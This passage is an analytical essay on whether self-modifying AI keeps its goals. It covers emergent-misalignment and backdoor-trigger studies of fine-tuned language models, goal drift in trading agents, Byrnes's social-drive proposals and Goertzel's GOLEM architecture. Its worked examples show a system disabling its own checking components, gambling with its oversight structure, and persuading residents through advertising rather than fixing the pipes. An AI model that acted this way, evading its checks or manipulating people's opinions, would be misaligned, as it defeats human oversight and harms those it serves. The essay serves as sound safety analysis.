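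Loosemore therefore expected the AI to look for a design that takes as much context into account as possible, which would be a swarm relaxation system. He also expected the AI to put its "checking code" in the most secure place it could. This code compares the AI's plans with what the programmers say they intended.

Yudkowsky had suggested such code himself, but then worried that an AI told to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore asked why an AI that is supposed to check with its programmers before acting would rewire them without asking first. He thought Yudkowsky had assumed, without saying so, that efficiency outranks every other goal, and that a designer could easily avoid this. His objection is fair if the instruction to ask first constrains every action. It is weaker if the AI only tries to maximise its programmers' satisfaction, since asking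 is then just one way to increase it.

Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, had already argued, in response to an earlier version of Loosemore's argument, that an AI can understand exactly what its makers meant and still not care about it. Others have given much the same reply. The AI's knowledge of what its makers wanted is one of its beliefs about the world, and it affects what the AI does only if the AI's goals make it relevant. The AI could carry out the drip plan even while agreeing that the plan is a mistake by its programmers' standards and that they would have written different code had they foreseen it.

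This is consistent, because being fallible gives an agent a reason to check its beliefs about how to reach a goal. A medical AI that isn't sure a drug works will run another trial, but it won't doubt that cures are worth having. The AI with the dopamine plan would have good reason to double-check the dose. Similarly, people who learn that evolution favoured sexual desire because it led to children still use contraception.

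Bensinger also pointed out that a mature AI might understand human values better than any philosopher, but programmers have to write the first version before that understanding exists. They could tell the AI to adopt the right values once it is clever enough to work them out. But they would still have to define "the right values" using their own imperfect understanding, and the AI would follow that definition, including any errors in it.

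Loosemore argued that if an AI can't see that making people happy involves giving them some say in the matter, it would also misunderstand many other subtle things, including how to outwit the people trying to switch it off. He asked why anyone would expect it to fail so badly at one task and excel at all the others. He said that critics had misread this argument about consistency as a claim that an AI too stupid to understand "be friendly" would be too stupid to do harm.

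Much of this dispute arises because the two sides assume different architectures without saying so. Loosemore had in mind an AI whose goal is the sentence "make people happy", which it interprets using everything it knows about happiness. Better understanding does improve the goal in such a system, and Loosemore is largely right about it. Bensinger and Yudkowsky were worried about an AI whose goal is a separate piece of code that, for example, counts smiles. That AI could know everything about happiness and still keep counting smiles.

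Modern practice gives some support to both sides. Developers have trained language models using the models' own understanding of written principles, so a system's grasp of ethics can shape its behaviour. But this happens because the developers chose to make that connection, not because the models read the principles and decided to be bound by them.

Even an AI that did want to reconsider its design would need a standard for choosing a new one. If that standard is its present goal of maximising pleasure, it will reject a design that makes the dopamine drip less likely. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to become more like the rational agents of economics, the opposite of what Loosemore predicted.

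### Why the redesigning would stop

Suppose Loosemore is right that a logical AI, aware of its own fallibility, would rebuild its motivation as a swarm relaxation system. The new system would be fallible too, because it learns its constraints from limited experience and can settle into a state that is better than nearby states but not the best overall. It would know this, so it isn't obvious why it would stop redesigning its motivation.

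Loosemore could reply that only the logical AI faces a contradiction, because it knows it makes mistakes but acts as though it doesn't. A swarm system constantly checks each thought against many others, so its behaviour already allows for error. This would remove one reason for redesign, but others would remain. The system might find that its constraints conflict, or that relaxation is too slow for some problems. It might also notice that its builders gave it a special attachment to humans because they were human themselves, and question whether that is a good reason to keep the attachment.

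This last possibility is awkward for Loosemore, who predicted in 2011 that a redesign would leave an empathic AGI's motivation intact, but in 2014 that reflection would make a logical AI abandon its original motivation system. Both predictions could be true if empathy holds up better under reflection than the goal of maximising pleasure does. His only argument for this was the attractor, which moves when the constraints change.

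### Seven billion human examples

Loosemore pointed to seven billion human minds mainly to answer people who make confident predictions about logical AIs. The example is much weaker as evidence that constraint systems keep their goals.

People do change their values. They convert to religions and leave them, give up eating meat, join violent movements and sometimes come to regret it. Most of these changes happen gradually, and the person usually endorses the new values at the end, as one would expect from the 60-step example. Many people also keep roughly the same character for decades. But if even one person in a thousand became seriously dangerous, that would be seven million people. Societies cope because the other 999 can usually restrain that person, but a single very powerful AGI might have nobody to restrain it.

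People also cannot rewrite their own brains. They can take drugs, undergo therapy or choose their friends, but they cannot edit the circuits that make pain unpleasant. Hunger and the wish for company return each day however a person's beliefs change. Some of the stability that Loosemore credited to mutually reinforcing constraints may therefore come from parts of the brain that learning barely changes. If so, the human example supports keeping part of the motivation system fixed, and an AGI free to redesign its whole motivation system would have no such part.

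### Evidence from trained neural networks

Today's language models are a partial test of Loosemore's idea that spreading motivation widely protects it. Whatever motivation they have is spread over billions of numerical weights, with no explicit goal statement. Unlike his design, however, they are trained to predict text and then to produce answers that people rate highly, and they generate text one piece at a time instead of settling into a stable state. Because of these differences, failures in these models can't refute his proposal, but they can show that spreading motivation widely is not enough to protect it.

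In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues changed the weights of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, by training it on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies code with a security flaw and doesn't mention the flaw. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the original model gave no harmful or hostile answers, while the retrained model gave them about 20% of the time. Some recommended that AI enslave humanity. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had chosen in advance, the retrained model's rate was about 6%.

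The same flawed code had no such effect when the user in the examples requested it for a computer security class, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered more than the code itself. In another version, the researchers trained the model to write flawed code only when a trigger phrase was present. The hostile answers appeared only with the trigger, so testing without the phrase would have missed them.

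Follow-up work suggests that the change can be very small. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on harmful advice, such as bad medical advice, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. They still got the effect when training altered only one layer of the network, through an adjustment built from two lists of numbers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) found an internal feature associated with toxic characters that strongly influenced the misalignment. They also restored good behaviour by training on a few hundred harmless examples.

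These results count against the idea that a bizarre new motive has to overcome thousands of constraints separately. The models had presumably learned from human writing how a malicious character talks, and a small change made that character more active. This resembles the case of the fly's misplaced legs. Mutual reinforcement may even have helped the change spread, since values that support one another can also change together.

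This evidence is limited because people imposed the training and the models had no chance to refuse it. Most of the retrained GPT-4o's answers were still acceptable, so its motivation had become inconsistent more than it had reversed. Loosemore could also object that nobody had raised these models to feel that they belong with humans, and that their training text was full of the selfishness and aggression he wanted to leave out.

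Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured a different kind of change in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. They gave language models a goal in their initial instructions and had them trade stocks in a simulation, which then put pressure on them to pursue competing objectives. The weights stayed fixed and only the text in each model's context grew, so in Loosemore's terms the experiment disturbed the system's state without changing its constraints.

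The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal in the hardest setting for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), roughly the length of a novel. But every model tested drifted to some degree, and the drift went along with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the text as it got longer. A model that has pursued one objective for a long time may keep pursuing it partly because the earlier text shows it doing so.

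So a system can drift even with fixed constraints if it keeps a record of past disturbances that influences what it does next. The models' goals came from written instructions, so the study provides little evidence about deeper motivation. The models also date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones, so the amount of drift measured may not apply today. Neither this study nor the work on emergent misalignment tested a model that could revise its own motivation.

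### Byrnes's human-like social drives

Steven Byrnes, of the research organisation Astera, is working on a more developed form of Loosemore's hope. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he imagines that someone has discovered how the human cortex produces intelligence and built an AGI on the same principles. The AGI learns by reinforcement, so it comes to want whatever its reward function scores highly. At first it is a "ruthless sociopath", and its builders ask Byrnes what reward function to write instead.

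His answer begins with two human drives. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend feels good about us and unpleasant to think that a friend feels bad about us. He argues that Approval Reward also makes people proud of being a certain kind of person, such as an honest one, even when nobody is watching. Both drives are reversed toward enemies, which leads to spite and a wish to pick fights.

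Like Loosemore, Byrnes would leave out the hostile drives, but he is more specific about how. The reward function would contain a setting for whether the AGI regards someone as a friend or an enemy, and the builders would fix it at "friend". He isn't sure this is safe, because people understand others' feelings partly by briefly simulating them, and an AGI that could never feel spite might simulate spiteful people badly. He allows that builders might have to include a little spite, perhaps only during training.

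Byrnes also doesn't expect empathy to be enough. An AGI with only Sympathy Reward would want people to feel as much pleasure as possible, and might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. This is nearly the scenario that Loosemore dismissed as incoherent, and Byrnes derives it from a form of kindness. He wants Approval Reward to counteract it by making the AGI take pride in respecting people's preferences. Designers would have to balance the strength of the two drives, and he calls the right balance an open question.

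Byrnes sets out his doubts as arguments between an optimist and a pessimist. The pessimist suspects that people are honest partly because they might be caught, so an AGI that nobody could catch might stop being honest. The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, neither of whom they could hope to manipulate. Byrnes concludes that some virtues can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the builders set up the AGI's motivation correctly.

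Another of their arguments resembles the 60-step example. The pessimist imagines an AGI that wants to maximise pleasure and also wants to follow social norms. It might satisfy both wants by shifting the norms a little at a time, without intending to, until they permit the drips. The optimist expects the part of the AGI that cares about norms to notice the pattern and object. He argues that human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single superintelligence could plan ahead. Byrnes leans towards the optimist. He thinks this failure is avoidable but a real possibility in practice.

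Byrnes also describes a "value drift dilemma". If the builders don't lock in certain values, such as the belief that torture is bad, nobody can predict what the AGI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. If they do lock them in, they prevent moral growth and create something brittle. He finds both options intuitively unacceptable. If he has to choose, he mostly favours leaving values open, as human societies do, and trusting the AGI to use its foresight to protect the values it considers important.

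Byrnes's favourite plan is to build an AGI that loves working out the truth and sharing it, and have it advise people on what to do about superintelligence. He writes that he hates the plan and expects it to fail, but that the alternatives he can think of seem worse. He gives self-modification little attention. The pessimist doubts that such a convoluted set of drives would survive it. In a footnote, Byrnes says he thinks all his proposals would be stable when the AGI reflects on them, "if they work at all", but that he hasn't thought about this very carefully.

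## How GOLEM tests its own revisions against a goal

Before adopting a new version of its inner program, Goertzel's GOLEM (Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture) predicts what that version would bring about and scores the prediction against the original goal. GOLEM keeps the goal in a separate component, so it judges every revision by the same standard, whereas Loosemore's system would judge each revision by constraints that earlier revisions might already have changed. Goertzel called GOLEM's outer structure a meta-architecture because the inner program could follow almost any AGI design.

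### From the Chinese parent to GOLEM

Goertzel introduced the design in March 2010 in a blog post, *Chinese Parent Theorem*. He divided the problem of building a predictably beneficial AGI into two parts, giving the system a good goal and making it "steadfast", which he informally defined as continuing to pursue the same goals over a long period. The post deals only with steadfastness.

The title came from a joke by a Chinese friend, who told Goertzel that a self-modifying AGI needs a traditional Chinese parent to watch it from outside and keep nagging it about its original goals. Goertzel then noticed that his draft already contained a similar external component, which scores the system's possible futures.

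*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) dates a manuscript titled "GOLEM" to the same year. In that manuscript, Goertzel loosened his definition so that a system also counts as steadfast if it stops acting. This makes sense for a safety property, because an AGI that can no longer keep its goals will usually do less harm by stopping than by pursuing different ones. But an AGI that ran a town's water supply could hurt many people by stopping.

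Goertzel published the GOLEM paper in 2014, aiming for AGI systems that were massively intelligent and able to improve themselves, but also "probably beneficial" and "almost surely not destructive". Müller (2016), in *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, which reprinted the paper, described GOLEM as a design that may preserve an AGI's initial, benevolent goals. But the mechanism doesn't depend on benevolence, and would preserve the goal of making paperclips just as well.

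In *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, a survey of his own work, Goertzel (2021) restated the design and defined steadfastness as preserving the initial goals while radically improving in general intelligence. This standard is harder to meet because it excludes systems that stop acting and systems that keep their goals by never improving.

### The parts and what passes between them

Suppose GOLEM runs a town's water supply. At any given time, its Operating Program controls its actions, such as when it pumps and how much water it keeps in each reservoir. GOLEM's other parts exist mainly to choose this program.

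The Historical Repository is a database of the system's past actions and internal states, along with what it has learned about its surroundings. In the 2021 version, Goertzel added a Memory Manager, which decides what to store and what to delete to make room.

The Searcher looks for a program that does well on whatever measure it receives. It can search for a new Operating Program or for a better version of itself. The Predictor takes a candidate Operating Program and a possible future world, and estimates the probability that the program would lead to that world. A "world" includes the system's own internal state as well as the town and its pipes. In the 2014 paper, Goertzel suggested using a powerful narrow AI to estimate probabilities, which would presumably serve as all or part of the Predictor.

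The Goal Evaluator, which is the Chinese parent, scores each possible world by how well it fulfils the goal. In 2010 Goertzel placed it outside the system, but in 2021 he listed it as one of the system's components and called its score the "utility" of a possible world. GOLEM therefore keeps something very like a utility function, but unlike an unrestricted self-modifying agent, it limits what the agent can rewrite.

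The Tester is a hard-wired program that backtests a candidate Predictor, measuring how well it would have predicted past events recorded in the Historical Repository.

The Metaprogram is a fixed program that runs the process. It uses the Searcher to find candidates and picks among them. It picks a Predictor based on the Tester's results, and an Operating Program by combining the Predictor's probabilities with the Goal Evaluator's scores. It picks a new Searcher based on the Predictor's estimate of the quality of the programs that Searcher finds. It also divides computing resources among these three searches according to a fixed algorithm.

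In the 2010 design, every choice made outside the Tester and the Goal Evaluator therefore depends on one or both of them, and no part of the system checks either one.

### The rule for choosing a program

In the 2010 post, Goertzel described choosing the Operating Program with the "maximum expected goal achievement". He gave no formula, but the natural reading is

P* = argmax over P of Σ Pr(W | P) × G(W).

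Here P is a candidate program and W is a possible future world. Pr(W | P) is the Predictor's estimate of the probability that P leads to W, and G(W) is the Goal Evaluator's score for W. P* is the program with the highest total. A real system could not list every possible future, so it would have to use a sample or broad classes of futures.

An ordinary agent with a utility function uses the same calculation to choose an action, but GOLEM uses it to choose the program that will choose the actions.

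Elsewhere in the same post, and again in 2021, Goertzel described the best program as the one with the "highest probability of goal achievement". The two descriptions are equivalent if the goal is all-or-nothing, but can differ if it allows partial success, as in the water supply example.

### One revision of the water supply

The Searcher has found a new Operating Program that moves water between reservoirs more often. This would prevent most shortages, but it might stir up sediment in the town's old pipes and contaminate the water. The Metaprogram has to choose between the new program and the old one. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

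GOLEM first needs to choose between two Predictors, one careful and one optimistic. The Historical Repository contains four earlier changes to the pumping schedule, and only the third led to contamination. For each change, the Tester gives both Predictors the data recorded up to that point and has them estimate the probability of contamination.

The careful Predictor estimates 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.2. The optimistic Predictor estimates 0.02 every time. Goertzel didn't specify how to grade the estimates, but a common method is to square the difference between each estimate and the outcome (1 for contamination, 0 for none), then average the squares, with a lower average being better. The careful Predictor gets 0.045 and the optimistic one gets about 0.24, almost entirely because it estimated 0.02 in the one case where contamination occurred. The Metaprogram therefore installs the careful Predictor.

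The Goal Evaluator scores a year of safe water at 100, a year with some shortages at 60 and a year with contamination at 0. The two Predictors' predictions differ only for the new program.

| Possible year | Score | Old program (both Predictors) | New program (careful Predictor) | New program (optimistic Predictor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe water throughout | 100 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Some shortages | 60 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
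| Contamination | 0 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Expected score | | 86.8 | 83 | 96 |

With the careful Predictor, the old program scores 86.8 and the new one 83, so the Metaprogram keeps the old one. With the optimistic Predictor, the new program would have won easily. The goal is the same in both cases, so whether the town gets the riskier program depends only on the quality of the Predictor.

The table also shows why Goertzel's two descriptions of the rule can conflict. If the goal counts as achieved only when the water is safe all year, the new program is more likely to achieve it, 0.80 against 0.70. A system following that rule would accept a much larger risk of contamination, because it would treat contamination and a minor shortage as equally bad.

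The results of whichever program runs go into the Historical Repository, so the Tester has more evidence the next time it compares Predictors. The Searcher can also improve. If another Searcher, given the same computing time, found a program with an expected score of 90, the Metaprogram would have reason to install that Searcher. GOLEM could become much more intelligent this way while its outer structure stays the same. Goertzel noted that a fixed structure of this kind doesn't limit the AI's algorithmic information content, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that could produce the AI.

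### Why the structure is part of the goal

Suppose the Searcher finds a third program that would disable the Metaprogram and the Tester and use their computing power to manage the pumps. The Predictor gives it a 95% chance of safe water all year and a 5% chance of shortages. Its expected score is 98, so the Metaprogram would choose it, and GOLEM would no longer check later changes against the original goal.

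Hard-wiring the Metaprogram wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since the Operating Program acts on the world, including the computer it runs on. A capable AGI might replace the chips or persuade an engineer to do it.

Goertzel therefore assumed that the goal includes preserving the overall meta-architecture as a subgoal. The Goal Evaluator can check this subgoal because the worlds it scores include the system's internal state. A world with safe water but no Metaprogram would score lower than one with safe water and the meta-architecture intact.

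Goertzel did not say how large the penalty for losing the structure should be, and its size can change which program wins. With a penalty of 10 points, the third program still wins by 88 to 86.8, but with a penalty of 20 it loses by 78 to 86.8. The penalty needed also depends on how well the alternatives score. In a severe drought, the best program that keeps the structure might have an expected score of only 40. A program that scores 98 before the penalty but loses the structure would then win by 48 to 40, even with a penalty of 50.

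GOLEM may still gamble with the structure when the penalty for losing it is large. Suppose the penalty is 100 points, but the third program has only a 5% chance of destroying the structure. The expected penalty is then 5 points, which leaves a total of 93, so GOLEM still chooses the program. If it took such a gamble at every revision, the chance that the structure had been destroyed would exceed 50% after 14 revisions. In this example, the penalty would have to exceed 224 points to make GOLEM refuse. Even a perfectly accurate Predictor would not help, because GOLEM would already be estimating the risk correctly.

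One remedy would be to reject any program with more than a tiny chance of damaging the structure, whatever its other benefits. But GOLEM might then reject many useful revisions, since a major change to a complex program is rarely completely safe.

### The conjecture

Goertzel conjectured that GOLEM will maintain its architecture while trying to maximise its goal, provided that the Goal Evaluator works correctly and nobody can interfere with the underlying hardware. He thought it very likely that someone could prove this and suggested calling the result the "Chinese Parent Theorem", but he offered no proof in the post. In the abstract of the 2014 paper, he called his argument "informal but careful".

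The post doesn't spell out every step of its reasoning, which is presumably as follows. At the start, the structure is in place and the Goal Evaluator gives low scores to worlds without it. The Metaprogram therefore chooses an Operating Program that it predicts will leave the structure in place. If the prediction is correct, the same Metaprogram makes the next choice using the same Goal Evaluator, and the argument applies again. The argument doesn't depend on how many revisions there have been or how unfamiliar the Operating Program has become.

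That is an advantage over the 100-unit network discussed earlier, whose standard shifted with each change. If a series of revisions began to produce worse results as measured by the original goal, the scores would fall and the Metaprogram would search for something better.

However, the argument holds only if the Predictor can recognise which programs would damage the structure, an assumption Goertzel did not list, and if the penalty is large enough to rule out gambles. His assumption about hardware is also strong, since it rules out sabotage and presumably accidental damage. In *Goals That Grow Back*, Goertzel (2026) argued that a checkpoint for deliberate changes is not enough by itself, because values can also wear away through forgetting and damage.

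Tim Tyler commented on the 2010 post that anyone designing such a system should first prove that it won't wirehead itself. Goertzel replied that GOLEM could wirehead itself only by modifying its structure or its Goal Evaluator, so a proof that both would last would also rule out wireheading. This argument covers a system that edits its own score, but not obviously one that feeds the Goal Evaluator a false picture of the world, because that would leave the structure and the Goal Evaluator intact.

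The conjecture is also narrower than what Yudkowsky wanted to prove. Goertzel proposed first proving theorems about goals that assume a fixed structure, then relaxing the assumptions one at a time. He thought the hard-wired parts were basic enough that a theorem would still cover a broad and interesting class of goals. This seems a sensible way to start on a difficult mathematical problem, though it depends on someone proving the first theorems.

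Even a complete proof that GOLEM preserves its structure would not show that it improves, because a system that rejected every revision would also keep its structure forever. In 2021 Goertzel acknowledged that it may be difficult to show formally that any particular version of GOLEM would improve itself at a useful rate.

### The Gödel machine's stricter test

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) had already described a self-improving system that changes its code only when it can prove that the change is worthwhile. The Gödel machine starts with a program for acting in the world, a program that searches for proofs, and axioms describing its hardware, initial code, environment and utility function. The proof searcher looks for a new piece of code and a proof that switching to it now would give higher expected utility than keeping the current code. When it finds both, the machine switches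 to the new code.

A Gödel machine that leaves its code alone can keep searching and switch to something better later. A proof that switching now is preferable therefore also shows that waiting for a better rewrite isn't worthwhile, given the axioms and the machine's utility function, which is why Schmidhuber called such rewrites globally optimal. GOLEM's Metaprogram has no comparable guarantee, because it picks the best program the Searcher has found so far.

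To adopt the new pumping program, a Gödel machine would have to prove that the program was an improvement, using axioms about the pumps, the pipes and the town's demand for water. GOLEM needs only an estimate, which makes it easier to build but also more likely to accept a bad revision, as the example of the optimistic Predictor showed. Schmidhuber pointed out that a Gödel machine, by contrast, must ignore any improvement it can't prove useful, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time or memory. And if the axioms describe the pipes wrongly, a program proven to be better might not be better in the real town.

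A Gödel machine may rewrite any of its code, including the proof searcher, if it can first prove that doing so is useful. But the 2010 version of GOLEM does not change its Metaprogram or Tester, even if better versions of them exist.

When a reader asked about the comparison with the Gödel machine, Goertzel called that machine "an obviously infeasible architecture". He said GOLEM could use the same rigorous and infeasible methods, or heuristic searches that usually work but come with no guarantee. He wasn't sure how strong the assumptions would have to be to get an interesting theorem about the heuristic version without a hideously complex proof.

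*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) notes that practical self-improving systems built on language models also replace proofs with empirical evaluation. One example is the coding agent in Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, which rewrites its own code and measures its progress on coding tests. This is closer to GOLEM's approach, but a coding test measures how well the new version writes code, not whether it would pursue the same goals outside the test.

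### Fixed and adaptive GOLEM

In the 2021 survey, Goertzel distinguished two versions of GOLEM. In a fixed GOLEM, the Metaprogram, the Tester, the Goal Evaluator and the structure of the Historical Repository never change. In an adaptive GOLEM, everything can change with experience, including those four.

Goertzel thought the fixed version would be easier to prove safe and the adaptive version would be better at learning. He also saw ethical and aesthetic reasons to prefer the adaptive version. He found it peculiar to permanently constrain an advanced system with requirements written by much less advanced ones. This concern is fair if the requirements contain mistakes, because a fixed GOLEM would preserve them. But a system becoming more intelligent than its makers doesn't mean they gave it the wrong goal.

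The 2010 conjecture applies only to the fixed version. A goal that includes preserving the structure gives GOLEM a reason to reject changes to that structure, so the makers of an adaptive GOLEM would have to remove or weaken that part of the goal. They would also have to decide how the system should choose a new Goal Evaluator. In 2021 Goertzel included the Goal Evaluator among the parts for which the Metaprogram seeks candidates, but he gave no standard for comparing the candidates.

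The obvious way to judge a replacement Goal Evaluator is to have the present one score the futures that the replacement would be likely to produce. The present evaluator would reject a replacement that gave high scores to very different futures, for the same reason that Gandhi would refuse the pill. But it might accept a much faster one that scored only one possible world in a hundred differently, because the time saved could improve planning. The replacement would then score its own successor, so an adaptive GOLEM could drift in small steps, much like the 100-unit network.

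Building the Goal Evaluator as another GOLEM doesn't remove the difficulty, because the new GOLEM would need its own evaluator. Goertzel pointed this out in 2010 and called that further evaluator the "Chinese Grandparent". The series has to end with an evaluator that isn't a GOLEM. He suggested a human, hard-wired code, or Coherent Aggregated Volition, his own proposal for having a computer combine the values of many people.

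If the ancestor combined people's values, it could keep following the same procedure while its verdicts changed as those people changed. Goertzel expected this, because living with a superhuman AGI would change what people want. Such a system would not stay consistent with our present goals forever, and he did not seem to mind. When another reader, Bob Mottram, argued that any system with inflexible goals will eventually go extinct, Goertzel said he tended to agree but thought it still worth designing for the medium term. He imagined an AGI that kept to humanity's collective goals long enough for people to become superhuman gradually, over perhaps a thousand years, so that they would remain recognisably themselves.

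Goertzel was also optimistic about a GOLEM that can change its goals. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) quotes him discussing such a GOLEM, one that starts from Hyperon, the AGI software framework he is developing with colleagues. He saw no rational reason to believe, as some theorists do, that such a system would end in megalomania, wireheading or total self-centredness. He suspected that if such systems tend towards any attractor, it is more likely a compassionate one, but he presented this as an intuition.

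## What GOLEM's goal preservation depends on

GOLEM can follow its selection rule exactly and still move away from its original goal. The rule relies on the Predictor's estimates, the Goal Evaluator's scores and the system's structure staying in place. A fault in any of these can change what the system does even if the original goal stays the same.

### A wrong prediction

Suppose the Goal Evaluator gives a score of 1 to a world that fulfils the goal and −1 to a world with serious harm. The present Operating Program has an 86% chance of the good outcome, so its expected score is 0.86 × 1 + 0.14 × (−1) = 0.72. The Searcher then finds a new program whose true chance of the good outcome is only 60%. Its true expected score is

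0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2.

The Predictor, however, estimates the chance at 95%, which gives

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90.

The Metaprogram compares 0.90 with 0.72 and installs the new program. The original goal in the Goal Evaluator is unaltered, but the chance of serious harm has risen from 14% to 40%.

This may not count as goal drift by Goertzel's 2008 definition, because the system still has its original goal. But someone watching only the system's behaviour couldn't tell whether its goal had changed or its Predictor had made a mistake.

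GOLEM can recover from some mistakes of this kind. If the same risk recurs every day, about four of the next ten days will go badly. If the Predictor's estimate were right, the probability of four or more bad days in ten would be only about one in a thousand, so the Tester would soon favour a different Predictor, and the Metaprogram could return to the old program. *OpenCog Hyperon* describes a version of GOLEM that tests new code systematically before installing it and can roll back if the code doesn't work. But rolling back doesn't help if the first bad outcome is irreversible, or if the new program has disabled the means of rolling back.

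The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thought that prediction errors undermine the whole argument that intelligent agents will preserve their goals. In his survey *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), he imagined an agent that predicts the consequences of changing its own reward function with 99% accuracy, which he considered superhuman. One decision in 100 would still be wrong. Since a superintelligent machine would make trillions of decisions per second, he concluded that it would go astray as soon as someone turned it on.

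This conclusion is too strong. Hardly any of those trillions of decisions would be about self-modification, and many wrong predictions would do little harm. But the 99% figure can also make an agent look safer than it is, because GOLEM picks the candidate program with the highest predicted score rather than a random one, and a program can score highly either because it is good or because the Predictor overrates it.

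For example, suppose the Searcher finds 100 new programs, all as bad as the one above, and the Predictor has an independent 1% chance of making the same mistake about each. The chance that it overrates at least one is 63%, and if it does, the Metaprogram will install a bad program. Correct estimates for the others don't help, because those programs score 0.2 and lose to the overrated one. With 500 candidates, the chance of a bad revision is over 99%. A more thorough Searcher therefore needs a more accurate Predictor, unless the Searcher also finds a program good enough to beat the overrated ones.

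### Why past data may not reveal the error

The Tester compares Predictors by how well they would have predicted past events. Two Predictors can make the same predictions for every past event but different predictions about what a new program will do.

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, gives a small mathematical example that translates easily to the town's water supply. Suppose the system has three valves, and a dangerous pressure surge happens whenever exactly one of valves 1 and 2 is open. A mistaken Predictor expects a surge whenever valve 3 is open. The Historical Repository contains three situations:

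| Open valves | What happened | Correct rule | Mistaken rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | No surge | No surge | No surge |
| 1 and 3 | Surge | Surge | Surge |
| 2 and 3 | Surge | Surge | Surge |

The Tester gives both rules a perfect score. If a new Operating Program opens only valve 1, the mistaken Predictor will fail to predict the resulting surge. A single record of valve 1 open alone would expose the mistake, but even a thousand more records of the same three situations would not.

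Lu also shows that testing can give a guarantee if the tester knows in advance what form the correct rule takes. A few well-chosen tests can then settle every future case. In this example three tests are enough, provided that no test's result follows from the other two. But Lu proves that no general algorithm can always work out a sufficient set of tests for arbitrary programs. Nobody knows in advance what form the rules governing a real town take, and GOLEM's Searcher may propose programs of any kind.

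Stopping the checks once the predictions stop changing isn't safe either. In one of Lu's simulations, a learner drew most of its examples from a familiar range and stopped consulting its teacher once its predictions had stopped changing. Its error rate exceeded the 2% limit in 193 of 600 trials.

This problem gets worse as GOLEM improves. Weaker programs produced everything in the Historical Repository, so it contains no examples of actions that only a more capable program could find. A new program also changes how people behave. If it prevents every small shortage for ten years, residents may stop storing water for emergencies, and a shortage that would once have been a nuisance could become a disaster. GOLEM could accept only programs that stay close to situations already recorded in the repository, but that would rule out many of the largest improvements.

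### Keeping the goal right as the world changes

Goertzel's conjecture assumes that the Goal Evaluator works correctly, but he acknowledged in *Chinese Parent Theorem* that it is hard to estimate how well one would work in the real world. A proof about GOLEM would show that an effective Goal Evaluator, the "parent" in the title, can produce an AGI that keeps its goals. Making the AGI beneficial would then depend mostly on the Goal Evaluator.

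Even simple goals are hard to write down. Yampolskiy points out that killing everyone would satisfy an order to make all people happy, since there would be no unhappy people left. He also describes the Open-Source Wish Project, which tried to phrase common wishes so precisely that nobody could grant them in a harmful way. Its wish for immortality specifies how quickly the wisher's body heals, how many days of illness a year are acceptable and which definition of a year applies. Even so, the project's website had a long list of corrections to the wish.

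A goal that is right at first can also go out of date. Suppose the builders define safe water by its levels of bacteria and sediment. Chemists later discover that traces of an industrial solvent in the reservoirs cause cancer, but the Goal Evaluator still gives a perfect score to years in which residents drink it. Adding a limit on the solvent to the definition clearly keeps to the spirit of the goal. Redefining safe water as water that makes nobody ill seems to do so too, but GOLEM could satisfy that definition by putting medicine in the supply.

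Goertzel called this kind of update the really hard problem, because the "spirit" of a goal is very subjective. Engineers can check whether a piece of code has changed, but they can't tell from the code what its programmers would have wanted if they had known about the solvent.

Replacing the Predictor can cause the representation drift that Herd and colleagues described. An early Predictor might describe the town in terms of reservoirs, pipes and illnesses, while a far better one might use concepts the builders never had. Something would have to translate the new descriptions into terms the Goal Evaluator's rules cover, and the scores would depend on that translation.

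### Who evaluates the evaluator

If the Goal Evaluator's goal can change, something has to decide which changes to accept. A second evaluator could do this, but its goal, such as "protect the residents' health as the town's founders understood it", could also go out of date. This leads to the regress behind Goertzel's joke about the Chinese Grandparent.

Goertzel preferred to solve this by relying on human opinion, combined by a computer. He pointed out that people already adapt their goals this way. Human opinion can respond to the news about the solvent without anyone having planned for it. But he expected the AGI to change those opinions too, and compared this to how dealing with a child changes a parent's ideas.

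Whether GOLEM would have a reason to manipulate people depends on whether it scores a future world by their present opinions or by the opinions they would hold after living in it. Suppose one program repairs a town's pipes, and another instead runs an advertising campaign that persuades residents to like the taste of the water. By the residents' present opinions, the first future scores 80 and the second 50. By their future opinions, the scores are 80 and 95. GOLEM repairs the pipes if it uses present opinions and runs the campaign if it uses future ones.

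Using people's present opinions for each decision removes the incentive to change those opinions, for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill. But opinions can also shift as a side effect, and GOLEM would use the shifted opinions for its next decision. People might not object, because the change could feel like ordinary life. Yampolskiy observes that most people oppose a direct change to their values by someone else but usually don't mind an indirect and gradual one, such as one caused by advertising.

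Some of these changes would be good ones. A town that stops tolerating lead pipes has learned something, and a GOLEM that kept the old opinion would be worse. Goertzel's proposal has no way to distinguish this kind of learning from manipulation. He described the joint development of an AGI and the population that guides it as a deep and difficult subject for theory, but did not pursue it further.

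### Wireheading with the structure intact

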